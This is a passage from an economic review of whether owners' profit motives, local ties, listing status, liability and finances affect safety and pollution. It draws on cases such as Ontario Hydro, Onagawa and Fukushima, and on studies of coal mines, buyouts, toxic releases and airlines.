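Both public and at-cost owners thus looked to large commercial operators for experience they lacked. Some evidence suggests that the operator matters more than the owner. According to *Owners of Nuclear Power Plants* (Reid and White, 2000), two municipal power agencies owned all of Catawba 2 in South Carolina in 1999. Duke, an investor-owned utility, ran it. Callan's ratings for operations and maintenance were both 2.00 at Catawba, and 2.00 and 2.17 at McGuire, which Duke both owned and ran.

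The South Texas Project has a non-profit operator, but its record is limited evidence about the effect of profit, because shareholders still gain if the operator spends less. STP Nuclear Operating Company runs the two reactors on behalf of their owners, who pay for the plant and take the electricity. In 1999 the cities of San Antonio and Austin owned 44 per cent of the plant, and two investor-owned utilities owned the rest. The non-profit's record is also hard to compare with that of the investor-owned utility that ran the plant before it. Both reactors began shutdowns of more than a year under that utility in February 1993, but they had restarted before the non-profit took over.

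### Output targets, staff and suppliers

Even without a profit-seeking owner, managers can face pressures besides the demand for cheap electricity. At Ontario Hydro, owned by the Canadian province of Ontario, they were under pressure to keep producing. The utility was one of the world's largest nuclear operators, with 19 working reactors at three stations. In 1997 a team of more than 75 specialists from Canada and the United States assessed the reactors and rated all three stations "minimally acceptable", the second-lowest of five grades and one step worse than "below standard" (Ontario Hydro, 1997). The plants still met the regulations, and the team judged the remaining safety margins sufficient.

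The assessors described a culture in which staff could cut corners, and said that people who had spoken up had lost their jobs or been sidelined. They also found that a "production mentality" dominated decisions. At the Darlington station, for example, managers began a major inspection on schedule even though staff had finished planning only about 60 per cent of the jobs. Control-room staff received 80 to 120 hours of continuing training, compared with 240 hours at the best nuclear stations.

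Andognini, who had become Ontario Hydro's nuclear chief, told the Select Committee on Ontario Hydro Nuclear Affairs (1997) that many skilled people had left when the utility stopped building reactors. In 1993 the utility had set its three stations in competition with one another, which led them to duplicate work. It met only about 40 per cent of its commitments to the regulator on time, and some unmet commitments were seven years old. So a government-owned utility can create rivalry between its plants even without shareholders, and can leave commitments to its regulator unmet for years.

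But Ontario Hydro commissioned this harsh assessment itself. Regulators had ordered every other nuclear recovery programme that Andognini knew of. He recommended taking seven of the 19 reactors out of service so that the utility could concentrate on the other 12, and the board agreed. The plan was expected to cost between 5 and 8 billion Canadian dollars, mostly for replacement electricity. A commercial owner might have found it harder to close so many reactors at once, but the province's guarantee of Ontario Hydro's debts may also have made it easier for the utility to let problems grow so expensive.

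Staff were another source of pressure. Ontario Hydro's *Nuclear Report Card* (1997), the second part of the assessment, describes agreements that guaranteed long-term employment and made it hard to bring in contractors. Many front-line workers took most of their direction from their union because no manager was clearly responsible for them. This resembles Glaeser's prediction that staff will gain control of organisations without shareholders to supervise them. But the assessment was written for management, and it blames weak managers far more than unions. The disorder also put workers at risk, through mistakes in the permits meant to protect them.

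The Soviet state put similar pressure on its plants, with worse results at Chernobyl, which a government ministry ran. Tests at another plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods in this type of reactor could briefly increase its power, but the authorities did not correct the flaw before the accident. On 25 April 1986, Chernobyl's operators were reducing power for a safety test. The electricity controller in Kiev, who had to meet demand but had no profit to gain from a delay, told them to keep supplying the grid. They waited about nine hours, and a less prepared night shift carried out the test, during which the reactor exploded.

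Suppliers may also have a profit motive to cheat, even when the owner does not seek profit. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which owns South Korea's reactors, is a subsidiary of a listed company in which the state holds a majority. In 2012 it disclosed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts, and it shut down two reactors to replace the parts. The next year investigators discovered forged test results for cables that control safety equipment during an accident, and more reactors had to shut down. Some of the officials who should have caught the suppliers were taking bribes. Prosecutors charged about 100 people, including a former head of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power.

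## Are operators rooted in the place at risk more careful?

The customers who owned Rancho Seco lived close to it and still put up with a badly run plant for years. The best-known case in favour of local roots is Onagawa, a Japanese plant with three reactors, further up the coast from TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi. Onagawa belongs to Tohoku Electric, a regional power company with its head office in Sendai, in the same prefecture as the plant. The earthquake and tsunami that wrecked Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 also struck Onagawa, the nuclear plant closest to the earthquake, but all three of its reactors shut down safely.

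### Onagawa and Fukushima

Meshkati and Ryu (2014), in *Onagawa*, put the tsunami's height at 14.3 metres at Onagawa and 13.1 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. The most obvious difference between the plants was the height of the ground. When Tohoku Electric planned Onagawa, its surveys suggested that tsunamis in the region had averaged about 3 metres, but it built the plant at 14.7 metres. TEPCO's site at Fukushima Daiichi was a natural bluff 35 metres high. In 1967 TEPCO cut 25 metres off the bluff, which saved construction costs and made it easier to bring in equipment. It put four of its six reactors on this lowered ground, only 10 metres above the sea.

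The water nearly reached Onagawa's reactors too. The National Research Council gives slightly different heights, 13 metres for the wave and 14.8 metres for the site, and reports that the ground near the plant sank by more than a metre during the earthquake. If the site sank by 1 metre, it was only about 80 centimetres above the wave. Four of the five power lines into the plant failed, and sea water entered the basement of one reactor building and disabled two emergency generators.

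Much of the credit for the high site goes to Yanosuke Hirai, vice-president of Tohoku Electric from 1960 to 1975. According to *‘Sense of duty’ prevented another Fukushima nuclear disaster*, Hirai's colleagues thought 12 metres would be enough and derided the proposal for 14.8 metres as excessive, but he had the authority to prevail. The sea would have flooded the site at 12 metres.

*Why You Haven't Heard About Onagawa Nuclear Power Station* (Ryu and Meshkati, 2014), which grew out of a student's term paper, argues that Hirai's insistence shaped the whole company. Staff trained regularly for tsunamis and went to seminars about them outside working hours. The company also kept revising its estimate of the highest tsunami that could hit the plant. The table compares its estimates with TEPCO's, in metres.

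| Date | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Around the time of planning or licensing | 3 | 3.1 |
| 1987 | 9.1 | – |
| 2002 | 13.6 | 5.7 |
| 2008 (trial calculations) | – | 8.4 to 10.2, with floodwater reaching up to 15.7 |
| 2009 | – | 6.1 |
| Height of the site | 14.7 | 10 (four reactors) and 13 (two reactors) |

Tohoku Electric's estimate more than quadrupled but never exceeded the height of the site, so the company could accept each new figure without rebuilding the plant. TEPCO's trial calculations in 2008 showed that floodwater could rise more than 5 metres above the ground around its four lowest reactors. Accepting that result would have meant paying for much better defences, and a year later TEPCO was still using a far lower estimate. A commission set up by Japan's parliament accused TEPCO of delaying tactics, including lobbying and presenting alternative studies. Tohoku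 Electric's managers may have been more honest about the danger, but they also had less to lose by being honest, because the company had already built on high ground.

Local ownership probably does not explain that choice. Both companies had shareholders entitled to the profit, and the same agency regulated both. Tohoku Electric had closer ties to the area, since it sold electricity there, while TEPCO's customers lived in and around Tokyo. But Hirai's colleagues worked for the same regional company and were content with 12 metres. Fukushima Daiichi might have survived instead if Hirai had worked for TEPCO.

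The danger was also easier to see at Onagawa. Tsunamis in 1896 and 1933 reached heights of up to 38 and 29 metres and together killed about 25,000 people (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015, *The Fukushima accident was preventable*). Both earthquakes began closer to Onagawa than to Fukushima Daiichi, so any company that built at Onagawa would have had to think about tsunamis. But Fukushima had warnings too. A catalogue published in 1974 listed the tsunami of 869 as one of the strongest in the region, and by the 1980s Tohoku Electric was looking for physical traces of it while planning a second reactor.

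Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, makes the comparison less clear. It had the same distant owner, and its estimate of the highest tsunami was even lower, at about 5 metres. The tsunami there reached 9 metres and flooded part of the site, but one outside power line kept working. Staff replaced damaged pump motors, laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable and brought all four reactors safely under control. TEPCO's distance from Fukushima did not stop its local workforce from responding well. With only two companies and three plants, chance could easily explain which plant had a meltdown.

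### Large companies and low-lying plants

Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti compared many more plants in *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective* (2013). For each of 89 coastal nuclear plants around the world, they recorded the heights of the plant and its sea wall, and the location of its backup generators. They then compared these heights with the highest waves on record nearby. This measures protection against a rare disaster more directly than a count of unplanned shutdowns does.

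Japanese plants were poorly protected by international standards, though protection varied a lot between plants. Older plants and those owned by the largest utilities, which in Japan were TEPCO, Kansai Electric and Chubu Electric, were particularly exposed. Fukushima Daiichi was not the most exposed plant in the country.

This fits the contrast between TEPCO and the smaller Tohoku Electric, but a large owner is not necessarily distant. Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, is in the region the company supplies. Large utilities may also have built earlier, when engineers knew less about tsunamis, or may have found it easier to resist regulators. The data do not show which of these explanations is right.

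Large fleets seemed to help American owners keep their reactors running, but the largest utilities in this comparison had poor protection against floods.

International comparisons like this also depend on how far back the records go. Written accounts of high waves cover about 2,000 years in East Asia but only about 350 in the United States. Only Japan had more inadequately protected plants than the United States, and a longer record might have made the American plants look worse.

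### Towns that come to depend on the plant

People who live near a plant sometimes want it to expand. Onitsuka (2012), in *Hooked on Nuclear Power*, describes how the towns around Fukushima Daiichi came to want more reactors. In 1958 the governor of Fukushima, who wanted to bring industry to the prefecture, approached TEPCO about building a nuclear plant. The leaders of two poor towns, Ōkuma and Futaba, were eager to host it, and in 1961 their assemblies voted to invite it.

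Their residents found out two years later. Ōkuma's assembly had set up a special committee to keep the negotiations secret, and young women who worked for TEPCO accompanied the engineers on site visits so that the group would look like hikers. In the two hamlets where the plant was built, about 30 per cent of residents said in a survey that they did not trust the claim that accidents would never happen.

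The plant soon funded most of the towns' spending. In 1978 it provided 88.5 per cent of Ōkuma's tax revenue, and by 1979 the town's budget was 26.6 times what it had been in 1965. But under laws passed in 1974, the state paid host towns large subsidies while a plant was under construction and cut them to about a quarter once it began running. Revenue from property tax on the plant also halved over its first five years.

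This gave the towns a reason to ask for another reactor. Suppose a town receives $4 million a year while a reactor is being built and $1 million a year once it is running. If construction of a second reactor begins when the first opens, the town receives $5 million a year instead of $1 million.

Futaba built sports grounds and a health centre, and then could not afford to run them. In 1991 its assembly invited TEPCO to build two more reactors. It withdrew the invitation after learning in 2002 that TEPCO had concealed problems at the plant. It renewed the invitation in 2007, when the town's debt payments were among the heaviest in Japan relative to its income. In April 2011, after the accident forced the town government to move to another prefecture, Futaba's mayor joined other host towns in asking the prime minister not to abandon the policy of building more reactors.

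Futaba did not own the plant, so its history is not direct evidence about local owners. But a town that owned its reactors would face the same temptation to add more. Dependence can also make an accident worse by encouraging a town to add reactors at the same site. Onitsuka points out that the crisis at Fukushima Daiichi lasted so long partly because four damaged reactors stood close together, which made each harder to repair.

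The towns' leaders also had limited freedom to choose. Japanese local governments got an average of about 70 per cent of their income from the central government, and Onitsuka argues that the state used this money to steer them towards nuclear power. A richer town, or one whose residents had voted on the plant, might have chosen differently.

A town that depends on a plant can still have a careful operator. Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues* reports that Onagawa has also received subsidies, jobs and roads because of its nuclear plant. These benefits gave residents little reason to demand a safer plant, but Tohoku Electric still built the best-protected one on that coast. The company seems to have kept much of the town's goodwill after the disaster.

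### Local commissions in France

France offers a better test of whether local people can make a plant safer by watching it. One company, EDF, owned all 58 French reactors, so ownership cannot explain differences between plants. A 2006 law requires every département (a unit of local government) that hosts a nuclear plant to fund a local commission to monitor the plant. Elected officials hold at least half the seats. The other members come from environmental groups, the plant's trade unions and the local public, and none of them is paid.

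The commissions cannot order a plant to do anything. They meet its managers and the national safety authority two or three times a year, receive a list of recent incidents and tell the public what they learn. Those with enough money also hire independent experts, for example to measure radioactivity in local streams.

In *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) examined whether managers behaved differently when their commission had more money. Their data cover 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015, and the commissions' budgets ranged from €4,000 to €198,000 a year. Managers must tell the national authority about every significant departure from the safety rules. They reported about 13 a year per reactor, but may have missed or hidden others.

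A département may give more money to a commission whose plant already worries people, so comparing well-funded and poorly funded commissions would be misleading. Bizet and colleagues therefore used errors in the départements' financial forecasts as an instrument, the economists' term for a source of accidental variation. A département that collects more revenue than it expected tends to give its commission more money two years later, once it has published its accounts. The forecasting errors should be unrelated to conditions inside the plant, so any change in reporting that follows them probably comes from the commission's larger budget.

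Each extra €1,000 in a commission's yearly budget led to about 0.13 more incident reports per reactor, a rise of 1 per cent. (Elsewhere in the paper, Bizet and colleagues say that a 1 per cent rise takes €2,000.) More reports could mean that more went wrong or that managers were more open. To find out which, the researchers looked at automatic shutdowns, which a manager cannot hide because the reactor stops producing electricity. Larger budgets had no detectable effect on these shutdowns or on the output lost to breakdowns and overrunning repairs. Bizet and colleagues conclude that managers reported incidents more fully but did not take more care.

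One measure of safety did improve as budgets rose. Reactors had fewer unplanned uses of their emergency safeguard systems, which happened about once every five years at the average reactor. But the estimated effect is implausibly large. It implies that an extra €7,500 a year, less than the cost of one part-time employee, would eliminate these events at the average reactor. With so few events to count, the estimate is weak evidence that the plants became safer.

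The finding about reporting is not very firm either. When Bizet and colleagues compare each reactor only with itself over time, the effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it disappears if they use the logarithm of the budget. However, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, 2020), which used data going back to 1978, also found that local monitoring made managers comply better with the reporting rules and had little or no direct effect on safety.

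Managers may report more because they are afraid of being caught if they don't. In 2014, for example, Greenpeace activists invaded the Fessenheim plant after the public learned that its managers had played down an incident. Fuller reporting could also make reactors safer in ways this kind of study would miss. The safety authority uses the reports to find design faults that many reactors share, so a report from one plant may prevent an accident at another.

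Professional inspectors may also do better work when they are close to a plant. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that American plants farther from the federal regulator's regional office have more safety incidents, even though every plant has resident inspectors. In a later version of the paper, Amore and colleagues attribute part of the variation in safety to the regulator's tendency to send less experienced inspectors to more distant plants. If they are right, the regulator could help remote communities by assigning its inspectors differently, without any change in who owns the plants.

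### Factories with distant or local owners

Factories routinely release toxic chemicals, so researchers have far more data on pollution than on nuclear accidents. Many American factories must report their releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Grant, Jones and Trautner (2004), in *Do Facilities with Distant Headquarters Pollute More?*, used it to study plants whose headquarters were far away, and found that these plants released less where residents had more associations, churches and informal places to meet. An organised community may therefore be able to make up for a distant owner, much as the French commissions got more information out of EDF.

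Family-owned companies provide a test of whether local roots make firms more careful when all of them seek profit. In *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures*, Berrone, Cruz, Gomez-Mejia and colleagues (2010) compared 194 listed American companies between 1998 and 2002. Those controlled by a family polluted less, particularly at the local level. Berrone and colleagues think such families will give up some profit to protect their name and their standing among their neighbours.

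Whether the chief executive belonged to the family made no difference, which suggests that the family's influence came from owning the company rather than managing it. In companies without a controlling family, pollution was worse when the chief executive owned more shares, so giving managers a larger financial stake did not have the same effect as family control.

Local shareholders may have some influence even when they own only a small part of a company. Kim, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Environmental, Social, and Governance Policies*, studied pension funds and other professional investors based near factories. A factory released fewer toxic chemicals when nearby investors owned more of the company, especially when those investors were public pension funds or funds that invest according to social criteria. These investors may have pressed for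 cleaner factories or preferred to buy shares in companies that were already clean.

Companies supply the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory themselves, which is a weakness of all three studies. The French evidence suggests that managers can change what they report without changing how safely they run a plant. A family that worries about its reputation has a reason to underreport its pollution as well as to reduce it.

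Even so, local ownership has better support than local management as a way to reduce harm. Ownership by families and nearby investors was associated with lower pollution, but having a family member in charge was not associated with any further reduction. The case for local managers at Onagawa rests largely on one unusual executive. The most careful study is of local oversight, but the benefit it found was fuller reporting rather than greater care.

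The evidence for local ownership also comes from profit-seeking companies and concerns routine pollution, which neighbours can often see or smell. It is little help in judging whether local owners prepare better for floods that nobody alive has seen. A good way to find out would be to add the distance between each plant and its owner's headquarters to Lipscy and colleagues' comparison of coastal plants.

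## Do the type of investor and its finances affect safety?

The family-controlled companies that polluted less than other firms were seeking profit too. Profit-seeking owners also differ in how soon they want their profit, how much of any damage they would have to pay for, and how much money they can spare. Most American research on these differences compares listed companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, with unlisted ones. (It often calls listed companies "public", which has nothing to do with government ownership.)

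### Pressure from the stock market

Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed 4,257 American coal mines, some of which switched between unlisted and listed ownership. A mine could switch because its owner listed on the stock exchange, for example, or sold the mine to a listed company. They compared each mine with itself over time.

Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. They record how likely each violation is to cause an accident. When a mine came under a listed owner, violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57 per cent, while more immediately dangerous violations did not clearly change. The gap between listed and unlisted owners was widest for violations that could have had the most severe consequences. We would expect this pattern if managers neglected precautions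 they would probably never need.

Mines also produced 13 per cent more coal per hour worked after they came under listed owners. Violations rose only at the third of mines whose productivity grew most over their lifetimes, which suggests that managers were trading safety for output.

Deaths rose too, by an estimated 0.097 a year per mine, compared with an average of 0.022 across the whole sample. The direction of the estimate is more believable than its size. Listed companies accounted for 22 per cent of the observations, so if the estimate applied to all their mines, listing would explain about 97 per cent of the deaths in the data, yet many miners also died at unlisted companies. Counting only accidents that killed a single miner gives a smaller increase, 0.059. The data leave out the worst American coal disaster of the period, the 2010 explosion at Upper Big Branch that killed 29 miners,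 because the mine was a joint venture.

Gilje and Wittry also estimate whether the extra risk paid off for shareholders. The additional coal was worth about $3.19 million a year at the average mine. After 215 fatal accidents at listed companies, share prices fell by an average of 1.4 per cent, which reduced a company's market value by about $31.6 million per accident. Multiplying that loss by the estimated 0.097 deaths a year gives an expected loss of $3.06 million a year, slightly less than the coal was worth. They conclude that listed companies take risks up to the point where further risk would cost more than it brought in. But the close match may be a coincidence, since it relies on the doubtful estimate of deaths.

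Pressure from shareholders may explain why listed companies run mines differently, since the differences in violations and output appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. An owner who runs the company can see that low prices are to blame for poor profits, but scattered shareholders may blame the managers and replace them. Managers of listed companies therefore have more reason to raise output quickly when prices fall. Lack of money is a less likely explanation, because unlisted companies faced the same prices.

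Unlisted owners may also care more about miners who live near them. Listing made a difference only at mines within about 105 miles of the company's headquarters. When the federal mine-safety agency moved its inspection offices much farther from some mines, violations rose only at those with listed owners. This fits the idea that unlisted owners protected their workers for reasons other than fear of inspectors.

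### When companies leave the stock market

If pressure from shareholders makes workplaces more dangerous, workplaces should become safer when a company leaves the stock exchange. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, tested this with companies bought by private-equity firms, which usually borrow much of the purchase price and aim to resell within several years. They found workplace records for 244 listed American companies that left the stock market this way between 1997 and 2007. They compared injuries at the companies' larger sites with injuries at similar sites elsewhere, from four years before each buyout to four years after it.

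Before the buyouts, about 6.7 workers in every 100 were injured each year. The buyouts reduced this by 0.74 to 1 injury per 100 workers, or 11 to 15 per cent. The improvement began in the second year, as one would expect if new equipment and training took time to work.

Inspectors' records suggest that safety really improved after buyouts, and that companies were not simply reporting fewer injuries. The chance that an inspection would find a serious violation fell by 22 to 29 per cent. The new owners cut employment by about 13 per cent, but cutting dangerous jobs does not seem to be the main reason injuries fell, because the cuts were heavier at sites where injuries had been less common.

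Injuries did not fall after private-equity firms bought companies that were already unlisted. In a draft of the same paper, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) took this as a sign that leaving the stock market had relieved managers of pressure for quick profits. Injuries also fell more at companies that had many stock analysts following them, shareholders who traded frequently, or more accounting adjustments that raised reported profits. In the later version, Cohn and colleagues call any conclusion about short-term pressure speculative, because these companies may differ from others in many ways. Their sample of already unlisted companies was also small.

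The researchers' interviews with executives gave some support to the idea that listed companies face short-term pressure. A former executive at one private-equity firm said that it sometimes expected profits to fall for two years after a buyout while it invested in improvements, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". An executive in the industry has an obvious reason to describe it this way, but some listed companies have clearly cut too much. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Investigators found that managers under intense pressure to cut costs had dropped the replacement of a pressure valve from the draft budget in each of the two preceding years, and that the valve's failure contributed to the accident.

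In both the coal and buyout studies, workers were safer when companies were not on the stock market, but the studies differ on whether safety reduces output. At the coal mines, output rose as safety got worse. After buyouts, executives said that closer monitoring and simpler ways of working had improved both. Perhaps managers who need higher output within months have to sacrifice safety to get it, while an owner with several years can reorganise the work. Disclosure may also improve safety. Gilje and Wittry cite a study by Christensen and colleagues, who found that mines became safer but less productive after a law required their listed owners to include safety records in financial reports.

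### Harm that costs the owner nothing

Injuries to workers lead to lost working time, fines and lawsuits for a company, so even a selfish owner has some reason to prevent them. Carbon dioxide from a power station costs its owner much less, because most of the damage falls on people all over the world. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared greenhouse-gas emissions from American companies between 2007 and 2016, controlling for industry, location, size, debt and other factors.

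Independent unlisted companies emitted 33 per cent less than comparable listed ones, and 72 per cent less in a separate dataset of the largest emitters. The second result is statistically much stronger than the first, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Companies owned by private-equity firms did not clearly differ from listed ones, though in one version of the analysis their sites emitted significantly more per dollar of revenue.

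These results depend heavily on the adjustments. Without them, independent unlisted companies emitted more than twice as much per dollar of revenue as listed companies, partly because more of them were in heavily polluting industries. For electricity companies, Shive and Forster could measure emissions per unit of power produced. On that measure, the unlisted companies emitted only about a fifth less, and adjusting for the age of their generators removed about half of that gap. Only 21 companies moved on or off the stock market during the study. Their emissions were also lower while they were unlisted, but so much else changed at the same time that Shive and Forster draw no firm conclusion from them.

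A bigger problem is that some of the unlisted companies had no investors. The most common kind of unlisted energy company in the data was a customer-owned cooperative, and the study could not separate cooperatives from other independent companies. Some of the difference may therefore come from customer ownership rather than from being off the stock market.

Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found a similar gap when they studied how factories responded to a new rule requiring them to disclose their emissions. Factories owned by listed companies performed worse than those owned by unlisted ones.

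At first sight, the two studies of private equity disagree. Buyouts made workplaces safer, but private-equity owners did no better than listed companies on greenhouse gases. One likely reason is that private-equity firms can profit from preventing injuries. Cohn and colleagues found that companies whose injury rates fell further after a buyout were more likely to return to the stock market later, which is usually the most profitable way for a private-equity firm to sell. Cutting emissions, by contrast, costs power companies money, and a buyer has little reason to pay more for a company that has done it. A longer time horizon may therefore help workers without helping outsiders. (Private equity's record in health care, where the people at risk are patients, is a separate matter.)

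How an electricity company's prices are set may have a similar effect. Shive and Forster found that utilities emitted more in places where regulators did not set electricity prices. American reactors that moved to market prices, however, had if anything fewer malfunctions. This may be because a reactor stops earning money when it malfunctions, while a coal plant can keep running as it emits carbon dioxide.

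### Parents that do not have to pay

The judgment-proof model predicts that owners take less care if the law lets them avoid paying for the harm they cause. The US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it possible to test this prediction on pollution that harms outsiders.

American law makes companies pay to clean up land they have contaminated. The average clean-up of a site on the federal government's priority list costs about $43 million, and some claims have exceeded $1 billion. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to recover the money from its parent company. Before 1998, courts in about half the country allowed this if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. Elsewhere, the parent usually had to pay only if it had abused the separation between the two companies, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected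 the broader rule that year. Since then, parents have also been liable if they ran the polluting site themselves, but not for ordinary supervision such as appointing directors and approving budgets.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants where this decision gave the parent company new protection with plants where the parent already had it, including plants owned by the same parent. The parent's management, finances and desire for profit therefore cannot easily explain the result. The data cover 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each.

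Over the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5 to 9 per cent more toxic chemicals into the ground than the other plants. They also became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to reduce pollution by changing their equipment or production process. Output and employment did not detectably change. In the terms of the economic model, the protection reduced care but left the level of activity about the same.

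The increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial health, where a parent's protection matters most. It was also larger when the parent was listed, was close to financial distress or paid executives in ways that rewarded risk-taking. Investors seem to have recognised the decision's value, since shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1 per cent around the time of the court hearing.

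The increase of 5 to 9 per cent is modest, partly because other laws still controlled how working plants disposed of their waste. The decision also made little difference to the many subsidiaries that could afford their own clean-ups. The figures come from the companies' own reports, as in other studies of toxic releases, but the decision gave plants no obvious reason to report more pollution.

Large companies seem to use the protection that subsidiaries offer. Lee and Bansal examined 7,400 sites belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups, and their results suggest that the groups place their most polluting activities in subsidiaries, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*.

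A company may be able to avoid paying for the harm it causes even without a subsidiary. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, give the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively. The resulting addiction and overdoses can cost society far more than courts will make the companies pay, and regulators struggle to observe the many business decisions that contribute to the harm.

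### Owners short of money

A company in financial trouble may cut safety spending because it needs the money immediately. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested for this effect in the records of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. It compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, so that losses caused by an accident could not be mistaken for its cause.

Airlines with operating margins (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 per cent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, but the effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. The pattern therefore cannot arise only because some airlines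 have good managers who are both profitable and careful.

The effect seemed strongest at small airlines, with no clear effect at large ones. Because there were too few accidents to be sure of this difference, Rose also studied less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986. Each additional percentage point of profit went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but higher profits went with more reports at large ones. The difference may arise because large airlines find it easier to borrow in bad years, or because regulators watch them more closely. More profitable airlines might also report incidents more fully, in which case the true fall in incidents at small airlines would be larger than the reported one.

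Madsen later studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found a different pattern. According to Brigham Young University, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than their recent performance. An airline whose results were 10 per cent above or below its profit target was 7 per cent less likely to have an accident.

This conflicts with the idea that poorer airlines are more dangerous, but both findings could be right. An airline with thin profits may struggle to pay for maintenance year after year. An airline just short of its target has another reason to economise, because a small saving might be enough to reach it, but that saving wouldn't help an airline far below its target. Cohn and colleagues cite a study by Caskey and Ozel that fits this explanation. It found more injuries at companies that only just met investors' quarterly profit forecasts.

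The buyout study also found that injuries fell less at companies that took on more debt, although it had debt figures for only some of the buyouts. On average, the benefits of private-equity ownership outweighed this effect. A private-equity owner can therefore give managers more time to improve safety but leave them less money to spend on it.

### What a comparison of profit motives can miss

Profit-seeking owners differ in their exposure to liability, time horizon and financial distress. The evidence on harm to outsiders is best for exposure to liability, because the court decision changed that exposure without changing the owner. The evidence on time horizon is mainly about miners and other workers, and is less direct. Financial distress seems to increase danger for airline passengers, and it also strengthened the effect of legal protection on toxic pollution.

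The worked example, which uses invented figures, shows how much these differences could matter. As before, an accident would do $100 billion of harm and the plant's company is worth $5 billion. Now suppose the company has a parent with another $20 billion, which the parent might or might not have to pay. The table compares several profit-seeking owners with the mildly altruistic non-profit described earlier.

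| Who decides | Loss that counts in the decision ($ million) | Yearly spending on care ($ million) | Yearly odds of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm whose parent must also pay | 25,000 | 50.5 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Non-profit that puts a weight of 0.1 on harm beyond its assets | 14,500 | 39.6 | 1 in 725 |
| Firm whose parent does not have to pay | 5,000 | 18.3 | 1 in 250 |
| Same firm, with managers who ignore 40% of the loss because they expect to leave | 3,000 | 8.1 | 1 in 150 |
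| Same firm, so short of cash that spending $1 feels like losing $2 | 2,500 | 4.5 | 1 in 125 |

The safest and most dangerous owners in the table both seek only profit. A researcher could therefore conclude that profit makes plants safer or less safe, depending on which of these two firms they compared with the non-profit.

Studies of non-profit and for-profit owners can make this mistake if they do not record debt and liability. If the companies in a sample are deep in debt and the non-profits have large reserves, some of the apparent effect of profit will be an effect of debt. If the non-profits are the ones short of money, the error can be in the opposite direction.

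Time horizon is harder to separate from ownership. A non-profit has no shares to sell, so freedom from the stock market is part of what makes it different. A study that compared non-profits only with unlisted companies would leave out that advantage. That comparison would be right for judging whether the ban on paying out profits improves safety by itself, but not what would happen if a listed company became a non-profit.

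A government may be able to make a dangerous plant safer without changing its owner. It could make the parent company liable for the plant's accidents, or require the plant to keep enough money for maintenance in bad years.

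## Do public and non-profit utilities do less damage than commercial ones?

Fines and liability make a company safer because its owners don't want to pay. A fine on a city waterworks is paid by the residents the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can hardly close the waterworks. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) argue in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that public bodies therefore have less reason than companies to obey environmental law. They compared thousands of American facilities to find out whether public ones break it more often.

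### American power plants, hospitals and waterworks

Konisky and Teodoro's study covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities. The researchers adjusted for state, year, size, past violations and local incomes, among other things.

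| Measure | Public facilities compared with private ones | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air-pollution rules in a given year | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| Serious air-pollution violations in a given year | 20% more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | 0.02 per utility per year |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | 0.18 per utility per year |
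| Fine after breaking air-pollution rules | 20% less likely | About 5 percentage points |
| Formal action against water utilities after a violation | 3% less likely | Could be chance |

The percentages sound large partly because violations were uncommon. In a typical year, about 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules, and 5 per cent did so seriously. Public ownership was therefore associated with roughly one more offender per hundred facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro included all other kinds of large polluter, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They prefer the narrower comparison because a public hospital resembles a private hospital more than a city incinerator resembles an aluminium smelter.

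For water utilities, the monitoring violations are better evidence about management than the health violations are. A utility can breach a health limit because its river is dirty, but if it fails to take samples on time, that is its own fault. A missed sample doesn't harm anyone by itself, though. Unsafe tap water does, but the people it harms are customers, so only the air-pollution results measure harm to outsiders.

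The study also provides little evidence about the effect of profit, because it groups all private hospitals together and most private hospitals in the United States are non-profits.

### Do fines work on public bodies?

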